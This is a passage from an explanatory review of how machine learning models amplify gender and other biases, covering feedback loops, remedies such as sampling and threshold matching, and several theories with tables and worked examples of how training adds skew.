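Hard predictions also don't always amplify a bias. In a collection of small pictures, half of them of dogs, the predicted share of dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to networks that fit their training pictures almost perfectly, including the exceptions. Such a network may give a new, unclear picture the label of whichever training picture it resembles. If two thirds of the training labels are "woman", about two thirds of the labels it copies this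 way will be too. The network then behaves like a sampler and loses as much accuracy on unclear pictures as a sampler does.

Their text experiment compared sampling from GPT-2's most probable words with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

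Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, directly tested how feedback affects gender bias by repeatedly training a small language model on short professional biographies that it had partly written itself. Their main score summarises how much the model's ability to recognise people's professions differs between women and men, so it measures unequal errors rather than a skew in the output. When each biography began with a few lines by a human, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. Over the same rounds, the model became better at predicting its own training text, which could make the training look successful.

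The pattern was less consistent in their other tests. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back at 13.5 by the fifth, as the model became worse at recognising professions. When each round restarted from an earlier model, the score fluctuated and ended at about 18 or 19. Proskurina and colleagues argue that unfairness appears before the model's general abilities collapse. The early rounds support this, but by the fifth round of the main test, the model's score on a broad knowledge test had fallen from 42% to 32%.

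Bias can also fade. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) gave a model 50 instructions, had it write five new ones from each, and repeated this for three generations without retraining it. One measure of gender bias rose by 36% when the original instructions had little bias, and fell by 26% when their bias was moderate or high. The researchers conclude that the text drifts towards the model's own level of bias. That is plausible for a model that never changes. However, the most biased set still scored well above the others after three generations, and a simpler count of stereotyped phrases hardly fell.

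### Remedies and what they cost

Sampling removes the amplification caused by always choosing the likelier answer, but it makes more mistakes. In the cooking illustration, choosing the likelier answer mislabels 17 of the 100 cooks, all of them men, while sampling mislabels about 23, split equally between women and men. Sampling could also give the same photograph a different label each time. For chatbots, turning up the temperature may not be enough to remove the amplification. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that such models can state a set of proportions correctly and still fail to follow them when asked for one answer at a time. The paper traces the problem to the later stages of training.

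Matching the training proportions usually lowers accuracy less than sampling does, because a program can limit its changes to the least certain labels. When partial evidence is so weak that choosing the most likely answer raises the share of women from 67% to 84%, moving the cut-off to restore 67% lowers accuracy from about 70% to 68%. Jia and colleagues' correction to the probabilities reduced accuracy only from 23.2% to 23.1%. But matching relies on new pictures having the same proportions as the training pictures, and it preserves any bias in the training data.

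A model could instead decline to answer when it is unsure. If pictures were either clear or unclear, it would label the 48 clear pictures correctly and leave 52 cooks without a gender label. With partial evidence, declining can backfire. Suppose the same model answers only when it is at least 80% sure. It starts from 67% for "woman", so modest evidence is enough to reach 80%, while "man" needs very strong evidence. The model would answer for about 24% of the pictures and say "woman" in more than 98% of those cases. To avoid this, the rule for declining has to depend on how much the picture shows about the person, not on how common women are among cooks.

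Neutral words such as "person" let a captioning model write a complete sentence without specifying gender. The captions lose detail, though, and Equalizer used a neutral word even for many people whom its baseline had described correctly. Neutral words also have to replace male and female words evenly, which they didn't in the animal stories.

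## Theory: what training itself adds

Choosing the most likely answer can't explain the 3.2 points of amplification already in the imSitu model's probabilities, so training must have added them.

Training doesn't always add a skew. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, describe a network trained on small pictures in which 30% of the dogs are labeled "cat". An ideal classifier would still call every dog a dog, because "dog" is the more likely label. A network trained until it fits every training picture calls roughly 30% of new dogs cats. It reproduces the proportion in its data even though it outputs a single label for each picture rather than probabilities. Without guidance, Kim and colleagues' small digit generator also came close to reproducing the proportions in its data. A theory of what training adds therefore has to explain when training adds a skew.

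### Weak cues that add up

Leino and colleagues split amplification into two parts. The first occurs even in the most accurate classifier. Their bell-curve formula gives its size, which is zero when the two classes are equally common. They trace the second part to gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. When data are scarce, gradient descent tends to give too much weight to features that only weakly predict the answer. If most of these features point to the same class, the errors add up.

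Suppose a model has to tell whether the cook in a picture is a woman or a man, and both are equally common. The face is a strong cue, worth 2 points towards "woman" or 2 points towards "man". The pictures also contain up to 20 background details, such as a patterned apron, each of which appears in 55% of the pictures of women and 45% of the pictures of men. The correct weight for each detail is about 0.4 points towards "woman". An average picture has 10 of them, so the model subtracts a constant 4 points to keep the scores balanced, and it answers "woman" if the total is positive.

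| Weight of each detail | Typical woman (11 details) | Typical man (9 details) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (correct) | 2 + 4.4 − 4 = 2.4 | −2 + 3.6 − 4 = −2.4 |
| 0.7 (too high) | 2 + 7.7 − 4 = 5.7 | −2 + 6.3 − 4 = 0.3 |

With the higher weight, the model labels a typical man as a woman, even though his face clearly indicates a man. This skew arises because the constant no longer balances the details. If the constant had also grown to 7 points, the totals would be 2.7 and −2.7, and the skew would be gone.

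Leino and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with equally common classes, one strong feature for each class, and a varying number of weak features that all pointed to the same class. They trained classifiers that add up weighted features, like the one in the earlier example, on 100, 500 or 1,000 data points. The classifiers predicted the class favoured by the weak features too often. The surplus grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more training data. Gradient descent produced it consistently, while other fitting methods produced less of it or hardly any.

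If the surplus comes from overweighted weak features, removing them should reduce it without making the classifier less accurate. The researchers ranked the features by their influence on the answer and kept only the strongest for each class. They searched for the cut-offs that left the least bias without lowering accuracy. In deep networks, they removed features only from the last layer. The table shows some of the results, with bias measured as the surplus of one label in percentage points.

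| Data | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "attractive" (deep network) | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Birds and frogs (deep network) | 1.8 | 0.4 | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Prostate | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 47.4 | 8.0 | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Glioma | 17.4 | 12.2 | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Colon | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| Artificial data | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9% | 74.8% |

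The CelebA result shows that a deep network can have a surplus that isn't needed for accuracy. It is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because only 50.2% of the network's features pointed to the more common label. The prostate and smokers classifiers had learned little and gave nearly the same answer every time. The method barely helped on the artificial data, which the researchers had built to show the effect. An older technique, which penalises weights so that many become zero, cut the bias on that data from 24.1 to 5.7 points, but accuracy fell to 71.4%.

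None of these tests measured an association with gender. The mechanism could still apply to the cooking pictures, since the training set probably has fewer than 200 of them with a labelled woman or man. It would also help explain why Wang and colleagues still found amplification after balancing imSitu, because equal numbers of women and men don't guarantee equal numbers of weak cues. But nobody has counted such cues in photographs of people.

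### Easy patterns

A weak cue misleads a model because training gives it too much weight. Training can also give a cue too much weight because the cue is easy to learn. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, worked out how this happens in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. In their example, a picture shows a boat on a blue background. Only the boat determines the correct label, but the background usually appears with it. To see how much a model relies on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and check whether the output still follows the original label.

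With enough data and no penalty on large weights, the model ignores the background. Developers usually add a penalty because it improves predictions on new data. The following figures come from applying the paper's formula to a simplified case with one number for the person, one for the background, and a correlation of 0.6 between them.

| Penalty | Weight on the person | Weight on the setting | Setting relative to person |
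|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

The penalty is lower when the weight is spread over two correlated cues than when it is all on one. As the penalty gets stronger, the weight on the setting first rises and then falls, because a very strong penalty shrinks all the weights. A classifier's output depends only on which answer scores higher, so the last column matters more, and it keeps rising.

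Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data, the penalty with the smallest error on new examples lies in the range where reliance on the background still grows with the penalty. A developer who tunes only for accuracy will therefore get a model that uses the background. They also show that a simplified type of very wide network behaves as if it had a penalty even when the developer sets none. Reliance is greater when the background varies in only a few simple ways, such as being more or less blue. Like the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, these results concern reliance on an easy cue, not exaggeration of the data.

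Bell and Sagun extend the preference for simple patterns to whole groups. In their tests, the easy and hard groups were the same size. The network eventually classified every training picture in both groups correctly, but it remained less accurate on new pictures from the hard group.

It's difficult to predict which group will be harder. Bell and Sagun found that the distance between the average images of two categories explained only about 6% of the variation in how well networks told them apart. The difficulty ranking also differed between types of network. An audit of the data alone would therefore miss the problem.

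They found the same effect in photographs of faces. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from a collection they had balanced by annotated race and age. The network was least accurate for faces annotated as Black, and most of the accuracy gaps between this group and the others were larger than when each group had its own network. The gaps between faces annotated as white and the other groups were smaller than expected. Adding pictures to the Black-annotated group until it was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others reduced its disadvantage. Showing the network the existing pictures twice as often helped less.

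### Unequal errors in a solvable model

Subramonian and colleagues built a mathematical model in which they could calculate such gaps exactly. It has two groups of people, each with its own relationship between features and correct answers and its own amount of random label error. The learner uses ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Before fitting, it randomly combines the original features into a chosen number of new ones. This random projection lets the researchers vary the size of the model, as a very rough stand-in for a neural network.

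If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the average errors on new examples from the two groups, their measure, the amplification of difficulty disparity, is

$$\text{ADD}=\frac{|R_2-R_1|\ \text{for the joint model}}{|R_2-R_1|\ \text{for the separate models}}$$

If the separate models' errors differ by 0.10 and the joint model's errors differ by 0.15, ADD is 1.5. A value above 1 counts as amplification.

Size matters most near the point where a model has as many adjustable numbers as training examples. There it can only just fit every example, which makes it very sensitive to errors in the labels. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, half from each group, and more than 10,000 features. Each separate model trains on 5,000 examples, so it reaches this point at 5,000 adjustable numbers. The error gap between the separate models grows there, and ADD falls below 1. The joint model reaches this point at 10,000 adjustable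 numbers, where ADD peaks well above 1. ADD can therefore be low because the separate models have become worse, even if the joint model treats the groups no more equally.

Beyond that peak, ADD generally stays above 1 when there are more features than examples. It is especially high when the two numbers are nearly equal.

With a strong penalty, ADD is close to 1 in models of any size. As the researchers weakened the penalty, ADD rose above 1 in models with more adjustable numbers than training examples and fell below 1 in smaller ones. In simple models, weakening the penalty has roughly the same effect as training longer. The theory therefore predicts that longer training widens the gap in large models and narrows it in small ones, and that an intermediate penalty or stopping time may be best.

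The researchers also trained a real image network on red and green digits. They assigned the colours at random but gave wrong labels to 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour differed a good deal in accuracy. A network trained on both colours did about equally well on each, because it could learn the shapes from the cleaner red digits and apply them to the green ones. ADD was below 1, as the theory had predicted.

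Subramonian and colleagues caution that their model is linear. Such a model often can't learn even what a single unit of an ordinary neural network computes, so some causes of amplification could differ in real networks. The theory also assumes that the features roughly follow bell curves.

Because ADD concerns unequal errors, the theory can explain the skew in the cooking labels only indirectly. For example, if 67 women and 33 men are cooking, a model that mislabels 5% of the women and 30% of the men labels about 74% of the cooks as women. A model that mislabels 30% of the women and 5% of the men labels about 49% as women. ADD doesn't depend on the direction of the 25-point error gap, so it doesn't distinguish between these two models.

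### From late learning to skewed answers

The theory of Bachoc and colleagues relates more closely to the labels because it predicts which group is disadvantaged. They study data with a large majority and a small minority. Each training step follows the average over all examples, so the majority determines almost every step. They prove that a model fitted to both groups lies very close to one that leaves out the minority, which they call a stereotypical predictor. Training can reach the stereotypical predictor first and then move away only slowly, because the minority has so little influence on each step.

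In their test on American census data, the minority was women with high incomes, who made up 3% of the training examples. Reaching 90% accuracy on this group took 416% more training than reaching 90% overall, or about five times as much. A developer who stopped when overall accuracy reached 90% would have a model that labels too few women as high earners. The model would exaggerate the link between men and high incomes unless it also missed enough high-earning men.

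The delay was shorter in larger networks but didn't disappear. In a test with ten kinds of small pictures, the researchers kept only 1% of the pictures of one kind. The delay was 450% for a network with about half a million adjustable numbers and 145% for one with 42 million. When they kept 80%, there was no delay. imSitu has about half as many male cooks as female cooks. That ratio falls between the cases tested, so it is unclear how much of the cooking result the delay could explain.

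*Initial Guessing Bias* (2023) shows that an untrained network can also favour some answers, and that this affects early learning. According to *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), some deep networks begin by giving nearly every picture the same label. The favoured label depends on the network's random starting weights, so this could make training runs differ, but it wouldn't consistently make networks label cooks as women.

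Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, offer a theory of why image generators produce skewed output. They compare a generator to a landscape with a valley for each remembered training picture. Random noise rolls downhill and becomes the picture at the bottom. Deeper generators compress pictures into more abstract descriptions, which merges neighbouring valleys. A merged valley mostly produces the more common type of picture.

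A simpler calculation shows why merging matters. Suppose 60% of the remembered faces are women's, and each new face takes the majority gender of its nearest neighbours. If the neighbours are a random mix, women make up 65% of the new faces with 3 neighbours, 73% with 9 and 85% with 25. This is the same effect as choosing the most likely answer, but here it happens inside the generator.

Hakemi and colleagues trained generators of different depths on CelebA, in which 58.3% of the faces are labelled female, and had them produce 10,000 faces without a prompt.

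| Generator | Female faces |
|---|---|
| Training data | 58.3% |
| 2 blocks | 59.7% |
| 2 blocks, enlarged | 59.2% |
| 3 blocks | 60.8% |
| 4 blocks | 62.8% |
| 5 blocks | 69.6% |
| 6 blocks | 71.2% |

The enlarged generator was meant to separate the effect of depth from that of size. In the corresponding experiment with digits, the enlarged shallow model had about as many parameters as the deepest one and still showed little amplification. With 10,000 faces, sampling error is only about one percentage point either way, but the table doesn't show how much two generators of the same depth would differ. The comparison with valleys is an analogy, and these experiments are the paper's main evidence that it applies to real generators. The paper concerns the overall share of women, not the link between gender and an activity.

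In chatbots, preference training can also skew the model itself. The skew needn't favour the gender that is more common in the training text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* describes a model that kept writing about a female doctor called Amelia. The paper proposes a separate reward for variety. At full strength, this reward would keep the answers in proportion to the raters' preferences, but the quality of the answers began to suffer, and a weaker setting worked best.

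### Where the explanations disagree

Biderman and colleagues argue that attempts to correct bias remain trial and error without theories that predict a model's behaviour from its data. The existing explanations lead to conflicting advice about training.

| Explanation | What becomes skewed | Longer training | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues | Share of each label | Less | No clear prediction |
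| Bell and Sagun | Errors | Less, after an early peak | Less, if wider |
| Subramonian and colleagues | Errors | More in large models, less in small ones | Often more |
| Bachoc and colleagues | Errors on a rare group | Less | Less |
| Hakemi and colleagues | Share of generated pictures | No prediction | More, if deeper |

In several of these theories, a model stopped early relies too heavily on whatever it learned first. This fits what Hall and colleagues found in networks trained on inverted pictures, where amplification was strongest at the start of training and then fell. Their finding seems to count against the prediction that longer training widens the gap in large models, although the two concern different measures.

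The evidence on penalties also conflicts. In Bombari and Mondelli's theory, a model relies less on an easy cue when the penalty is slightly weaker than the one that gives the highest accuracy. Hall and colleagues, however, found the least amplification at a penalty almost three times stronger than the one that gave the highest accuracy.

An experiment with artificial pictures could separate some of these explanations. Researchers would make two groups equally common, give each an equally strong cue, and add weak background cues that mostly point to one group. They would train networks of several sizes on small and large sets of these pictures, save copies of the networks throughout training, and record both the probabilities each network assigns and the label it chooses.

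The most accurate classifier would show no skew, because neither group is more common. If Leino and colleagues are right, the trained networks would favour the group with more weak cues, though less so with more data, and the skew would reverse if the weak cues pointed to the other group. The theory of Bachoc and colleagues predicts a delay only in a version where one group is made rare. If their theory is right, errors on the rare group should then fall with further training. A gap that kept widening in the largest networks would instead support Subramonian and colleagues.
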